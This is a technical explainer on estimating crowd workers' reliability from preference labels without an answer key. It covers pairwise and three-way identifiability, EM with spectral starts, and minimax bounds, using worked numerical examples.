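| Accuracy when the second response is better | 70% | 90% |
| How often a worker picks the first response | 50% | 50% |
| How often two workers agree | 58% | 58% |
| How often three workers all pick the first response | 18.5% | 17.3% |
| How often three workers all pick the second response | 18.5% | 19.7% |

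An analyst with only one or two labels per comparison could never tell these crowds apart, however many workers they contained. With three labels on the same comparison, the crowds do differ, but by little more than one percentage point, so the analyst would need thousands of such comparisons to be confident.

Let b be the share of comparisons whose first response is better minus the share whose second is. For each worker, let a be the sum of the worker's accuracies on these two kinds of comparison, minus one. Jaffe and colleagues show that if labels are coded as +1 and −1, the covariance of two workers' labels is (1 − b²)aᵢaⱼ. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so higher values of a can always offset a more lopsided balance, and pairwise covariances alone cannot determine b. The corresponding quantity for three workers, −2b(1 − b²)aᵢaⱼaₖ, depends on b differently, and combining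 the two gives b.

Preference data can avoid this problem, because a developer who shuffles the responses knows that b = 0, and Jaffe and colleagues show that pairs suffice once b is known. The earlier annotator who favours the first response has accuracies of 95% and 73%. Her agreement with her peers gives a = 0.68. She picks the first response on 61% of comparisons and the second on 39%, a difference of 0.22. Her two accuracies are then (1 + 0.68 + 0.22)/2 = 0.95 and (1 + 0.68 − 0.22)/2 = 0.73.

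Two workers can be enough if the analyst can sort the items into two groups with different balances. Hanada and Futami do this with a predictive model's score, following a method that Hui and Walter devised in 1980 for medical tests. The balance of each worker's labels differs between the groups in proportion to that worker's a, which gives the ratio of the two workers' values. The covariance of their labels gives the product. The model's score need not be accurate, but each worker's error rates must be the same in both groups, which is doubtful if one group contains the harder items.

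Ties or other additional labels make the problem harder. Jaffe and colleagues prove that pairwise data generally do not determine the full confusion matrices, even when the labels are merged into two classes in every possible way and the results are combined. Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, recover the matrices by combining pairwise and three-way statistics, provided that the labels annotators give differ enough between the true classes.

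Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, found conditions under which data on pairs of annotators is enough. The simplest condition is that, for each label, some annotator almost never gives it wrongly. If one annotator says "tie" only when the responses really are tied, then the labels that others give to those comparisons show how they treat ties. The analyst doesn't need to know who this annotator is, and one very good annotator can meet this condition for every label. Ibrahim and colleagues also prove a result under a weaker condition, which requires two groups of annotators with sufficiently varied strengths. With only two labels, however, the weaker condition also amounts to having annotators who never give a certain label wrongly. Neither result determines which class is which, an ambiguity much like that of the mirror solution.

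This effort is useful because items labeled by the same three annotators are scarce. A dataset with two labels per comparison has none. In MultiPref, each comparison has four labels, which give six pairs of workers and four triples. But its 227 workers can form about 25,700 pairs and 1.9 million triples, so an average pair shares about 2.4 comparisons and an average triple 0.02. Estimating three-way rates as precisely as pairwise rates also takes more joint labels, by a factor that Ibrahim and colleagues put at no less than proportional to the number of classes.

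### Labels without names

All these results require the analyst to know which labels came from the same person, which users of Anthropic's public data do not know. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that any number of anonymous choices between two responses reveals only how popular each response is. A 50–50 split fits equally well with a crowd in which every person wavers, one in which half the people firmly prefer one response and half the other, or one in which everybody sees a tie and chooses at random because the form requires an answer. Any test based on such labels is wrong at least half the time in at least one case.

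Asking the same people twice would identify the second crowd, because its members would never contradict themselves, while members of the other two would do so half the time. Letting people declare a tie would then separate those two crowds. But repeated questions measure only consistency, and a worker who reverses every answer is as consistent as an honest worker of the same skill.

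## How do spectral methods give EM a good starting point?

EM may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood, so it can fail to find the workers' reliabilities even when the labels determine them. A spectral method can supply a better starting point by computing a rough estimate of each worker's reliability from the table of agreement rates. EM then refines that estimate.

### How EM gets stuck

EM cannot move away from some starting points. If the analyst starts every worker at 50% accuracy, the expectation step makes both answers equally probable on every comparison. The maximization step then counts each label as half correct, so every estimate stays at 50%.

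EM also gets stuck if it starts with a worker's accuracy at 100%. In the earlier example, Anna was right 80% of the time, Ben 90% and Carla 70%. Suppose all three label the same comparisons and EM starts with Carla at 100%. It then treats her labels as certainly correct, so her estimate stays at 100%, and it scores the other two by how often they match her. This gives 62% for Anna and 66% for Ben, and later rounds don't correct these estimates. Starting from majority votes can cause the same problem when labels are scarce, because a worker with three labels who was in the majority each time begins at 100%. A common remedy is to add a few imaginary labels to each worker's record, which keeps every estimate away from 0% and 100%.

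Majority votes are also a poor starting point for EM if many workers are inverters. Dalvi, Dasgupta and colleagues (*Aggregating Crowdsourced Binary Ratings*, 2013) simulated 100 workers and 1,000 items, with equal numbers of good workers (θ = 0.8), inverters (θ = −0.8) and random clickers. Majority vote got nearly half the items wrong. EM also made many errors when even the busiest workers had labelled few items, but was competitive when they had labelled many.

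More data does not necessarily make up for a bad starting point. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) compared random and spectral starts for EM on a related kind of latent-variable model, using simulated binary data. When the sample grew from 1,000 to 4,000, the estimation error barely changed with random starts, from 1.37 to 1.32, but fell from 0.30 to 0.20 with spectral starts. EM also needed only about four rounds with spectral starts, compared with 20 or more with random ones.

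Spectral methods are for analysts who have overlapping labels but no trusted answers. An analyst who has some trusted answers can start EM from those. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark for models that process video and sound, based each annotator's initial confusion matrix on that person's errors on a trusted subset. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) had only two annotators, both language models, and started EM from 400 human labels. Since two annotators' labels are generally not enough to separate their reliabilities, its estimates must depend heavily on the human labels and the study's prior assumptions. *LADDER* (2026), which applied the Dawid–Skene model to single labels, also reports that the gains depended on the starting point.

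### The pattern in the agreement table

For two workers, C is twice their agreement rate minus one, and in the one-coin model it equals θᵢθⱼ. The triangle identity used three of these values at a time. A spectral method uses all of them at once, in a table with a row and a column for each worker. For Anna (θ = 0.6), Ben (0.8) and Carla (0.4), the products are:

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Row total |
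|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 1.08 |
| Ben | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 1.44 |
| Carla | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Mathematicians write this table as the matrix θθᵀ and say that it has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same list, (0.6, 0.8, 0.4). An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. Here θ itself is one:

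(θθᵀ)θ = (θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ_W²) θ

The factor in brackets is the eigenvalue. It equals Wq, where q, the crowd quality, is the average of θ² over the W workers. All the other eigenvalues are zero. The leading eigenvector (the one with the largest eigenvalue) therefore gives the workers' reliabilities in the right proportions, and the eigenvalue sets their size. Only the overall sign is undetermined, as in the mirror solution.

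The analyst can find this eigenvector by repeated multiplication, using the power method. Every worker starts with a score of 1. A worker's new score is the sum of their C values with each peer, each multiplied by that peer's current score. The analyst then rescales the scores and repeats the step until their proportions stop changing. Workers gain by agreeing with high scorers and lose by agreeing with anyone whose score is negative. In the table above, the first multiplication gives the row totals, which are already in the proportion 0.6 : 0.8 : 0.4.

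Real tables depart from this pattern. The C values contain sampling error, and each diagonal entry is 1 instead of θ² because workers always agree with their own labels. The diagonal error matters a lot with only three workers. If Anna, Ben and Carla's table has 1s on its diagonal, the leading eigenvector gives reliabilities of 0.78, 0.83 and 0.64. The distortion shrinks in larger crowds because each diagonal entry is too high by at most 1, while the leading eigenvalue grows with the number of workers. For 100 workers with θ = 0.68, that eigenvalue, Wq, is 46.

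### Two early spectral methods

In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Ghosh, Kale and McAfee (2011) wanted to detect spam and abuse on websites from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Their table has a row and a column for each item instead of each worker. To fill in the entry for two items, they multiply each worker's two labels, coded as +1 or −1, and add up the products over all workers. The entry's expected value is +Wq if the two items have the same true label and −Wq if they have opposite ones. The leading eigenvector of the expected table is therefore the list of true labels, and the signs of the observed table's leading eigenvector sort the items into two groups.

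Ghosh and colleagues can decide which group is which only if they know that a particular rater is right more than half the time. They then estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of items on which the rater's label matches the inferred one.

If everyone labels everything, and there are enough workers and items, they prove that the share of wrong labels is at most a constant times

(1/q) √(log W / (WN))

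with high probability. If each worker labels a random tenth of the items, the bound is ten times as large. The method did better in simulations than the bound suggests. With 1,000 workers, 5,000 items and about 50 labels per item, errors disappeared once crowd quality reached 0.3.

The method also tolerates a few saboteurs. A colluding group that labels arbitrarily adds to the error bound only the group's size divided by the product of q and the number of other workers. With five colluders and 95 honest workers of θ = 0.68, that is 5/(0.46 × 95), so the share of wrong labels rises by at most 11 percentage points. A saboteur who must keep one fixed accuracy does the most damage by clicking at random, since the method can reverse the labels of a worker who is usually wrong.

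Real workers choose how much to label, and some label far more than others. Dalvi and colleagues designed their method for such uneven data. Each entry in their table of workers is a pair's number of agreements minus its number of disagreements. The expected entry is the number of shared items times θᵢθⱼ, so two mediocre workers who share 500 items can have a larger entry than two excellent ones who share five. The table's leading eigenvector therefore depends on both the workers' reliability and how much they label.

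Dalvi and colleagues separate the two with a second table that counts only the shared items. One of their algorithms finds the leading eigenvector of each table and divides the first by the second, worker by worker. The other divides the tables first, which gives the observed C for each pair of workers who share items and a zero for each pair who don't. Those zeros lower the scores of workers who have few peers. To correct for this, the algorithm builds another table with a 1 for each pair who share items and a 0 for each pair who don't. It then divides the leading eigenvector of the table of observed Cs by the leading eigenvector of this one. Both algorithms limit their estimates to the range from −1 to 1.

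Their proof covers the first algorithm and requires a well-connected crowd. If two groups of workers share few items with each other, the eigenvector may mostly describe one of the groups. For a well-connected crowd in which every worker has r labels and every item has ℓ, the average squared error in θ is, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

1/ℓ + 1/√r

With two labels per comparison, the first term alone is 0.5. In a crowd with q = 0.46, guessing θ = 0 for everybody would give an average squared error of only 0.46. The 1/ℓ term comes partly from the diagonal. The constants are also large. For a crowd of 100 workers with q = 0.46, the theorem requires about 17,000 labels per worker when the error parameter is 0.5 and the chance of failure is 5%.

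In their simulations, the second algorithm performed well with both inverters and uneven workloads, while EM did slightly better when there were no inverters. However, Dalvi and colleagues had also refined the spectral estimate from the eigenvectors with an iterative fitting procedure. Like EM, this procedure can stop at a local optimum, and they found that the spectral estimate was a good starting point for it.

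### The one-coin algorithm

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proved error rates for a modified form of EM. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, objected that such a guarantee concerns the highest point of the likelihood, so in practice it doesn't help an analyst whose EM has stopped at a lower point. They combined a spectral start with EM and proved a guarantee for the whole procedure.

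Their algorithm for the one-coin model needs only agreement rates. To estimate worker i's accuracy, it picks the pair of other workers, a and b, for which C is furthest from zero, then applies the triangle identity to all three workers.

Choosing the pair this way keeps the identity's denominator, the pair's own C, away from zero. Suppose a fourth worker, Dan, has θ = 0.1. To estimate Carla's θ, the algorithm could divide by the Anna–Ben value, 0.48, or the Anna–Dan value, 0.06. If sampling error lowers the denominator by 0.03, Carla's estimated θ rises by 3% with Anna and Ben, but by 41% with Anna and Dan.

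The algorithm chooses the sign of each θ based on whether the worker tends to agree or disagree with one reference worker. If the estimated accuracies then average less than one half, it reverses every sign, on the assumption that the crowd is better than chance on average. Finally, it runs at least one round of EM.

Zhang and colleagues describe the case in which every worker labels every item, and say that the algorithm is easy to adapt to missing labels. However, the rule for choosing a pair works badly on very sparse data. Two workers who share a single comparison have an observed C of either +1 or −1, the most extreme values possible, so the rule would tend to select the pairs about which the analyst knows least. An eigenvector is safer on such data because it combines evidence from all of a worker's peers.

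### The three-group algorithm

The methods so far estimate a single accuracy for each worker. Jain and Oh had criticized existing spectral methods for handling only two labels or splitting a task with more labels into a series of two-label tasks. Zhang and colleagues' general algorithm estimates full confusion matrices for any number of labels, k. It needs statistics on labels from three workers at a time, which are scarce for any three individuals, so it splits the workers at random into three groups and treats each group as one composite worker.

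The algorithm codes each label as a list with a 1 for the chosen answer and 0s elsewhere, so picking the first of two responses is (1, 0). A missing label is all zeros. For every item, the algorithm averages the lists within each group of annotators. It then multiplies two groups' averaged lists together and averages the products over all items to get the second moment, a k × k table. The third moment is calculated the same way from three groups and is a k × k × k cube.

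The groups make different errors, so the algorithm first converts the lists of groups A and B into the form that group C would have produced. The conversion for A multiplies the table for C and B by the inverse of the table for A and B, in which B's error rates cancel. After the conversion, the moments have a simple structure:

M₂ = Σ wₗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ and M₃ = Σ wₗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ ⊗ μₗ

Here wₗ is the share of items whose true answer is l, μₗ is group C's average list on those items, and ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The algorithm has to recover each wₗ and μₗ from these sums.

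The two crowds from the previous section, which cannot be distinguished using pairs of labels, show how this works. In this example, every worker labels every item. The workers within each crowd are all alike, so the conversion changes nothing.

| | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average list when the first response is better | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.4) |
| Average list when the second response is better | (0.3, 0.7) | (0.1, 0.9) |
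| The same lists after whitening | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0.5) and (1, −2) |
| Squared lengths after whitening | 2 and 2 | 1.25 and 5 |
| Share of comparisons (1 / squared length) | 50% and 50% | 80% and 20% |

M₂ is the same for both crowds, with 0.29 on the diagonal and 0.21 elsewhere. Whitening is a change of coordinates that turns M₂ into the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. In this example, whitening replaces a list (x, y) with (x + y, (x − y)/0.4). The true lists are then always at right angles to each other, and the length of each depends only on how common its answer is. But many pairs of lists at right angles are consistent with M₂, including those of both crowds, so the algorithm needs M₃ to find the correct pair.

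The algorithm finds the directions with the tensor power method, which resembles the power method for matrices. It multiplies the whitened cube by a trial direction twice to get a new direction, then repeats the step with that new direction. If Crowd 2 is the true one and the trial direction is (1, −0.1), the second number becomes −0.21, −0.47, −1.05, −1.78 and −1.99 in successive rounds, approaching (1, −2). The algorithm then looks for the remaining direction. Reversing the whitening turns the results back into (0.1, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.4).

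The algorithm must still match each list to a true answer. It assumes that each group, on average, gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one, so it assigns (0.1, 0.9) to comparisons whose second response is better. Individual workers may violate this assumption.

In the last step before EM, the algorithm estimates each worker's error rates, which EM then uses as its starting point. It cross-tabulates the worker's labels with the average labels of another group, whose error rates it has already estimated, and removes the effect of the group's errors by multiplying by an inverse matrix. It then rescales the result so that the probabilities for each true answer add up to one. Sampling error can make some of these estimated probabilities negative, so in practice Zhang and colleagues raise any value below a small threshold, by default one in a million, to that threshold.

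If every comparison has only two labels, none has labels from all three groups, so every entry in the observed cube is zero and the algorithm cannot start.

### What the theorems require

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 1 concerns the spectral stage of the general algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, every entry of every worker's confusion matrix is within a small ε of the truth if the number of items satisfies

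N ≥ c k⁵ log((k + W)/δ) / (ε² π² w² σ¹³)

where c is a constant, π is the smallest share of items that any worker labels, and w is the share of the rarest true answer. The quantity σ measures how well the groups' labels distinguish the answers. It is the smallest singular value of the table for two groups, and in the two crowds above it is 0.08. Raised to the thirteenth power, that puts a factor of about 180 trillion into the required number of items. Sparse labels make the requirement worse, because σ shrinks with the square of the share that workers label. If every worker labels half as many of the items, the formula requires about 270 million times as many items. A proof can overstate what an algorithm needs, and this one surely does, but it offers no reassurance about sparse data.

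Theorem 2 describes what EM adds. Let ρ be the smallest entry in any confusion matrix. Let D be the average information per worker about each item, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labels a worker gives under the two true answers that are hardest to tell apart. A missing label counts as zero information. The theorem requires a start within α = min(ρ/2, ρD/16) of the truth, along with

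W ≥ c [log(1/ρ) log(kN/δ) + log(WN)] / D and N ≥ c log(Wk/δ) / (π w α²)

One round of EM is then enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to recover every true label. For worker i and true answer l, the squared error in the worker's probabilities is at most

48 log(2Wk/δ) / (πᵢ wₗ N)

The denominator is the expected number of comparisons with true answer l that the worker has labelled. Apart from the logarithm, the rate is the same as an analyst would get by checking the worker against an answer key, because once EM has recovered all the true labels, estimating a worker's error rates only requires counting. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches this rate up to the logarithm.

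The condition on W amounts to a condition on the number of labels per comparison, because WD is that number times the average information in a label. For workers who are right 84% of the time, a label carries about 1.13 units of information. Using the constants from the proof, 100,000 comparisons with a 5% chance of failure would need about 850 labels each. The starting estimate would also have to be very accurate, with each entry within about 0.011 of the truth even if every worker labelled every comparison. Zhang and colleagues call this a rough start because the tolerance does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows, whereas EM's final error does.

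Theorem 4 covers the one-coin algorithm when everyone labels everything. Its condition on W is the same, and its condition on N is

N ≥ c log(Wk/δ) / (κ₃⁶ min{κ̄², ρ², (ρD)²})

With two labels, κ̄ is the amount by which the average accuracy exceeds one half, and κ₃ is the distance from one half of the third most informative worker. It is the third worker who matters because the triangle identity needs three. All accuracies must lie between ρ and 1 − ρ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then recovers every true label, and for every worker

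|p̂ᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ 2 √(3 log(6W/δ) / N)

The sixth power is milder than the thirteenth in Theorem 1, and the shares of the different answers no longer matter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the one-coin model is more robust. The guarantee is still impractical. If every worker is right 84% of the time and δ is 5%, the constants in the proof require about 1,600 workers who each label about 60 billion comparisons. The theorems are more useful for showing how the error depends on the size and quality of the data than for planning a project.

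### Does the spectral start beat majority vote?

Zhang and colleagues tested the general algorithm on simulated data with 100 workers and 1,000 items, each with two possible labels. They drew each worker's accuracy on each kind of item at random between 30% and 90%, which left many workers worse than chance on at least one kind. The table gives the share of items with a wrong inferred label, averaged over ten runs. Both versions of EM ran for ten rounds.

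| Method | Workers label 20% of items | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral start, then EM | 7.64% | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| Majority-vote start, then EM | 7.65% | 0.84% | 0.01% |
| Majority vote alone | 18.85% | 7.97% | 1.57% |
| Ghosh and colleagues' method | 12.35% | 4.52% | 0.15% |
| Dalvi and colleagues' method | 10.49% | 4.52% | 0.15% |

At 20% density, the results from the two starting points differ by one item out of 10,000 across ten runs. The improvement comes from EM itself, which removes more than half of majority vote's errors and does better than the two earlier spectral methods. Even the sparsest test had about 200 labels per worker and 20 per item, and preference datasets usually have far fewer per item.

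EM converged in fewer rounds from the spectral start, both for the labels and for the confusion matrices. To see why, suppose a crowd contains one inverter, who is right 16% of the time, while the honest workers are right 84% of the time, and every comparison has two labels. The inverter agrees with honest peers on 27% of comparisons. A majority-vote start counts those as correct and the ties as half correct, so it estimates the inverter's accuracy at 63%. With the honest workers' accuracy fixed at 84% and plenty of overlaps, EM lowers this estimate to 42%, 30%, 24% and 21% in the first four rounds and eventually reaches 16%. The triangle identity gives 16% immediately. However, a few extra rounds of EM add little computation, since each round takes time proportional to the amount of data.

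The spectral start also has a guarantee, which Zhang and colleagues do not prove for a majority-vote start. The guarantee matters most where majority votes are bad, as in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation with as many inverters as good workers. For a mostly honest team with many labels per comparison, majority votes are probably good enough. A developer who fears a large group of saboteurs has more reason to run EM from both starts and compare the likelihoods. If the two runs reach different solutions, the one with the higher likelihood fits better, although a solution and its mirror image can fit equally well.

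### Newer variants

*Multi-Agent Fact Checking* (2025) notes that EM's guarantees rely on an accurate starting point estimated from a large batch of items, and that the analyst has to store every label. It proposes an EM-like estimator that updates as labels arrive.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, apply the rank-one idea inside EM instead of before it. They drop the assumption that all comparisons are equally hard. Each response j has a reward rⱼ, and worker s prefers response a to response b with probability

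1 / (1 + exp(−βₛ(rₐ − r_b)))

The worker's competence βₛ ranges from −1 (an adversary) through 0 (a random clicker) to 1 (an ideal annotator). Even an ideal annotator is close to guessing when two responses have nearly equal rewards.

The expectation step here calculates a weight for each comparison instead of estimating true labels. These weights turn the awkward logistic likelihood into a quadratic one. In the maximization step, the unknowns form a rank-one table with entries βₛrⱼ, one row per worker and one column per response. The algorithm alternates between fitting the competences with the rewards fixed and fitting the rewards with the competences fixed. Shejole and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, every local optimum of this step is nearly as good as the best one. They report that the method outperforms several alternatives and withstands large numbers of spammers.

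Their guarantee for the whole procedure is weaker than Zhang and colleagues'. The likelihood rises in every round, but the algorithm may settle at a point below the global maximum, so the starting point still matters. The mirror solution also remains, because reversing the signs of all rewards and competences leaves every probability unchanged.

The method can learn from workers who never label the same comparison, if the same responses appear in different comparisons. This suits a project that ranks a fixed set of responses against one another. In typical preference data, each prompt has its own responses, and a response that appears in only one comparison with one label can't link one worker's labels to another's.

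## What is the smallest error any method can reach?

The guarantees for spectral methods and EM require far more labels than preference datasets contain. This is partly because the proofs are loose, and a better algorithm might also need fewer labels. The minimax error shows how much improvement is possible. It is the error that the best possible method makes on the hardest case in a stated class, so a lower bound on it limits every possible method.

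The usual way to prove a lower bound on error is to find two cases that produce nearly the same data. Suppose a worker is right either 80% or 84% of the time, and a developer checks 100 of the worker's labels against an answer key. The expected number of correct labels is 80 in one case and 84 in the other, but chance typically moves the count by about 4. The best rule is to guess 84% when the count is above 82, and even that rule is wrong about 30% of the time. An estimate less than two percentage points from the true accuracy would identify the right case, so every method must miss by at least two points about 30% of the time in at least one of the cases.

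The general argument measures the difference between the two cases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If each comparison contributes a divergence of D, then after N comparisons any rule picks the wrong case with probability at least ¼e^(−ND) in at least one of the two cases. Halving the distance between the cases divides D by about four, so halving the estimation error takes about four times as much data.

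### If the analyst had an answer key

Zhang and colleagues prove such a bound in their Theorem 3(b). Take worker i and the comparisons whose true answer is l. For any method, the expected squared error in the worker's label probabilities on those comparisons is, in the worst case, at least

c × min{1, 1/(πᵢ wₗ N)}

where c is a constant, πᵢ is the share of comparisons the worker labels and wₗ is the share whose true answer is l. The product πᵢwₗN is therefore the expected number of relevant comparisons the worker has labelled. The proof compares a worker who gives two labels equally often on these comparisons with one who slightly favours the first. It assumes that the analyst knows every true answer, and hiding the answers can only make the problem harder.

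In the earlier example, each member of the team of 100 had 1,050 labels and each worker in the open crowd had 21. If a worker is right 84% of the time and we checked all their labels against an answer key, our estimate of their accuracy would typically be off by about 1 percentage point for a team member and 8 for a crowd worker. The errors in θ are twice as large, about 0.02 and 0.16.

This bound is too optimistic for sparse data because it includes every label. If the correct answers are balanced, a worker's label on a comparison that nobody else has labelled gives no information about the worker's reliability. The team member has only about 100 comparisons with a second label. If we knew the correct answers to only those, the error in θ would be about 0.07.

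### When the answers are hidden

Bonald and Combes prove a stricter bound that takes account of the hidden answers. They assume that each worker labels each comparison with the same probability α, independently of the others, so two workers share an average of

s = α²N

comparisons. Two features of the crowd determine how hard the problem is. One is a, the geometric mean of the second- and third-largest values of |θ|. For Anna (0.6), Ben (0.8) and Carla (0.4), it is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49. The other is b, the sum of all the workers' θ values, which the analyst assumes to be positive.

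Their Theorem 1 considers crowds in which these two quantities are at least a and b, for values of a and b between 0 and 1. For small enough ε and δ, no method can keep every worker's error in θ below ε with probability above 1 − δ in all these crowds unless s exceeds both

c₁ (1 − a) ln(1/4δ) / (a⁴ε²) and c₂ (1 − a)⁴ (W − 4) ln(1/4δ) / (a²b²)

with c₁ = 1/512 and c₂ = 1/1,024. (The published statement prints a minimum over crowds, but the two-case argument establishes the result for the worst crowd.) The first condition concerns the size of θ and the second its sign, and each comes from a pair of crowds that are hard to tell apart.

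In the first pair, only three workers are informative and everyone else clicks at random. Here is an example with a = 0.5 and ε = 0.05:

| | Crowd 1 | Crowd 2 |
|---|---|---|
| θ of the best worker | 1 | 0.9 |
| θ of the second and third workers | 0.5 | 0.556 |
| θ of everyone else | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement between the best worker and either of the other two | 75% | 75% |
| Agreement between the second and third workers | 62.5% | 65.4% |
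| Agreement in every other pair | 50% | 50% |

To decide whether the best worker is flawless or wrong 5% of the time, the analyst must detect a difference of three percentage points in how often two other workers agree. With two labels per comparison, those two workers would both need to label roughly 1,000 of the same comparisons for the analyst to choose the right crowd 84% of the time. Hiring more workers who click at random would not help. The difference in C (twice the agreement rate minus one) is about 4a²ε. The data needed grows with the inverse square of that difference, which explains the a⁴ε² in the theorem. If the second and third workers were half as reliable, they would need to share about 16 times as many comparisons.

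Of the four strong workers in the second pair of crowds, two are honest (θ = a) and two are inverters (θ = −a). The other W − 4 workers are barely better than chance, and their θ values add up to b. Exchanging the honest workers and the inverters leaves every agreement rate among the four unchanged. The sum of all θ also stays at b, so the honest pair can be identified only from the weak workers' labels, not from the assumption that the sum is positive.

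With 50 workers, a = 0.9 and b = 1, each weak worker is right 51.1% of the time, and agrees with an honest expert on 51.0% of shared comparisons and with an inverter on 49.0%. An analyst who gets the direction of this difference wrong misestimates θ by 1.8 for all four strong workers. Adding more weak workers while b stays at 1 makes the problem harder. If their number doubles, each has half the θ, so each overlap provides a quarter of the evidence. There are only twice as many overlaps, so the total evidence falls by half, and the required s therefore grows with W.

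Neither pair includes workers who coordinate or change their accuracy from one comparison to the next, such as the corrupted workers that Ma and Olshevsky allow. Including them could raise the minimax error but not lower it, because the hard crowds above would still be possible.

### Triangular Estimation

Bonald and Combes also give an algorithm, Triangular Estimation, whose error has nearly the same form as their lower bound. It finds the size of each worker's θ by applying the triangle identity to that worker and the pair of peers whose C is furthest from zero. Zhang and colleagues' one-coin algorithm chooses peers the same way.

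The two algorithms choose signs differently. Triangular Estimation calculates θ times b for each worker with the earlier sign formula (θ² plus the sum of the worker's C values). It uses the worker whose result is furthest from zero as a reference and gives that worker's θ the same sign as the result. Every other worker's θ gets the reference worker's sign if the two tend to agree, and the opposite sign otherwise.

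In the second hard case, the expected number is 0.9 for an honest expert, −0.9 for an inverter and 0.02 for a weak worker, so the algorithm will probably choose one of the four strong workers as its reference. That worker's sum combines the small amount of evidence from each of the 46 weak workers. If each pair shares 625 comparisons, the sampling error in the sum is about 0.3, which is small enough that the sign is almost always right.

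The algorithm needs only two running totals for each pair, the number of shared comparisons and the number of agreements minus disagreements, so it can update its estimates as labels arrive and then discard the labels. It does not use EM.

Theorem 2 guarantees that every worker's error in θ is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if s is at least as large as both

c₁′ ln(6W²/δ) / (a⁴ε²) and c₂′ W ln(4W²/δ) / (a²b²)

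provided that ε is less than both 1 and b/3. Apart from constants, a logarithm of W and the factors of 1 − a, these are the expressions in the lower bound. No other algorithm can therefore improve much on how the required data grows as ε, a or b shrinks. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for the one-coin algorithm, the theorem also covers crowds with strong opposing camps and a small b. Bonald and Combes give an example of such a crowd in which the earlier guarantee can require more workers than there are, however many the developer hires.

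The theorems are much less useful for estimating how many comparisons a real project needs. The constants in the proofs, c₁′ = 69,120 and c₁ = 1/512, differ by a factor of 35 million. For 100 workers with a = 0.68, an allowed error in θ of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, the lower bound is about two shared comparisons per pair, and the upper bound is 1.8 billion.

### Simulations with 50 workers

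Bonald and Combes simulated three kinds of crowd, with 1,000 runs for each setting. Every crowd had 50 workers, who each labelled a random quarter of the comparisons, so a comparison had 12.5 labels on average. The first crowd was meant to be easy and had 1,000 comparisons, of which each pair of workers shared about 62. The other two were the hard cases and had 10,000 comparisons each, of which each pair shared about 625. The table shows the largest error in θ among the workers, as the paper defines it, averaged over the runs.

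| Crowd | Dalvi and colleagues' second spectral method | Spectral start, one round of EM | Spectral start, ten rounds of EM | Triangular Estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 workers with θ = 0.3, 25 random clickers | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| 25 workers with θ = 0.9, 25 random clickers | 0.265 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.038 |
| Three informative workers, a = 0.55 | 0.459 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
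| Three informative workers, a = 0.95 | 0.522 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| Opposing camps, b = 1 | 0.222 | 0.533 | 0.389 | 0.061 |
| Opposing camps, b = √50 | 0.075 | 0.437 | 0.030 | 0.045 |

With opposing camps and b = 1, Triangular Estimation had an error of 0.061, compared with 0.389 for ten rounds of EM from a spectral start. Bonald and Combes blame EM's starting point and suggest using Triangular Estimation to start it instead. That seems sensible, because ten rounds of EM gave the smallest error in every other row.

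The reported errors look too small to be the largest among 50 workers, and may instead be averages over workers. In the first crowd, each random clicker has about 250 labels. Even scoring the clickers against an answer key would leave an average error of 0.05 for each, and the largest of 25 such errors would usually exceed 0.1. EM's reported error in the second row is 0.022. The comparison between methods is probably still informative, but the table can't be relied on as a limit on the error for one suspect worker.

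Resolving the camps becomes much easier once b reaches about √W. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* finds a similar threshold for majority vote when everyone labels everything. In a large crowd where √W workers are perfect and the rest answer at random, majority vote gets about 16% of labels wrong. With far fewer perfect workers, it does hardly better than guessing. An honest team of 100 with θ = 0.68 has b = 68, well above √W = 10, so the sign of θ is not the main problem.

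### Total overlap or overlap per pair?

Zhang and colleagues' bound depends on how many comparisons a worker has labelled, and Bonald and Combes's on how many each pair shares. On sparse data these give very different answers. In the team of 100, where 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons have a second label, each worker has about 100 overlaps but shares only about one comparison with any particular colleague. (Scattering the same 105,000 labels at random would give each pair about 11 shared comparisons, but about a third of all comparisons would get no label.)

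The relevant count depends on how many peers are informative. If only three teammates are informative, the analyst has about three useful overlaps, which are too few for any method to estimate the worker's reliability well. If most of the team is competent, the analyst can pool a worker's overlaps with everyone. Suppose the peers have an average θ of 0.68. A worker with reliability θ then agrees with them at an expected rate of (1 + 0.68θ)/2. With 100 overlaps, the analyst can estimate that rate to within four or five percentage points, which gives an error of about 0.13 in θ.

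| Evidence about one member of the team | Typical error in θ |
|---|---|
| Answer key for all 1,050 labels | A few hundredths |
| Answer key for the 100 comparisons with a second label | Just under 0.1 |
| 100 overlaps, pooled over competent peers | Just over 0.1 |
| One shared comparison with each of two particular peers | About 1, so no useful estimate |

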